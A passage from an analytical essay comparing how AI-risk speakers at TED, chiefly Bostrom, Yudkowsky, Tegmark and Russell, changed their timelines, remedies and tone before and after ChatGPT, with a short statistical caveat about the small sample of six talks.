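Yudkowsky gave no date in either period. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) argued that no event would make everyone agree it was time to act. He cited a 1960s experiment in which smoke filled a room. When people were alone, 75% reported it, but only 10% did when two actors beside them ignored it. A fire alarm helps because it makes leaving socially acceptable.

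ChatGPT came closer to being such an alarm than the essay implied anything would. Bostrom told UnHerd that public discussion had shifted radically within six to twelve months, mainly because people had seen for themselves how much the technology had improved. But experts still disagreed about how close AGI was, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

His remedy and tone changed a great deal, mostly before ChatGPT's release. In April 2022 he wrote that humanity's chances were so poor that people should aim to fail with more dignity. Two months later, *AGI Ruin* still assumed that survival would require a careful team to build a limited AI that could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, for instance by destroying the world's GPUs. In 2023 he asked governments to stop dangerous AI development instead.

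Harris has continued to discuss AI risk on his podcast, interviewing Russell and Marcus together in March 2023 and Yudkowsky and Soares in September 2025. His choice of guests shows that he still considers the danger important, but it is weak evidence of whether his timeline or proposed remedy has changed.

### TED's choices

TED's choice of speakers had a large effect on the tone. Bostrom might have told a TED audience in late 2023 that fear of AI could go too far, and Yudkowsky might have used a 2016 talk to explain AI risk with the example of the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

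Anderson, the head of TED, had also become more cautious before ChatGPT. In the 2019 conversation, he told Bostrom that he used to be "fully on board" with the view that people can't hold technology back, but no longer was. He pressed Bostrom to consider negotiating strict rules for synthetic biology, as governments had done for nuclear weapons, and called it a "naive dream" that technology would always be a force for good. This was four years before TED added Yudkowsky to the programme at the last minute.

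The length of a talk also affects what speakers can cover, and a short slot can make them sound gloomier if they cut the hopeful parts. In the first six minutes of his 2015 talk, Bostrom said that superintelligence was possible but did not mention that it might be dangerous. He said he was "fairly optimistic" only after thirteen and a half minutes. Tegmark spent the last third of his seventeen-minute talk in 2018 on the futures people might choose, and had much less time for them in 2023.

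That doesn't explain Yudkowsky's conclusion, since he reached the same one in much longer works. A lack of rehearsal doesn't explain it either. Three weeks before TED2023, he had called for a worldwide ban in an essay for *Time*, which he had been able to revise. In the same essay, he called for governments to be willing to bomb data centres that broke the ban.

### Six talks

Three talks from each wave would be a very small sample even if TED had chosen its speakers at random. There are 20 ways to divide six talks into two waves of three, and in two of them the three most alarming talks are all in the same wave. If the year made no difference to how alarmed a speaker was, a perfect split like this would happen by chance 10% of the time. If you compared three unrelated features, such as date, remedy and tone, the chance of at least one perfect split would be 27% (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>).

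The split between the earlier and later talks isn't perfect, because Marcus was less worried about extinction in 2023 than Bostrom had been in 2015. It also depends on which talks are included. The 2023 speakers would look much less alarmed as a group if they included Ng, Luccioni and Brockman.

The changes in individual speakers are better evidence, especially since Tegmark, Russell and Yudkowsky all moved from advocating research towards advocating legal limits. But these changes weren't independent, because Tegmark's institute organised the pause letter that Russell signed, and the three had known each other's arguments for years. Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought its demands were too weak.
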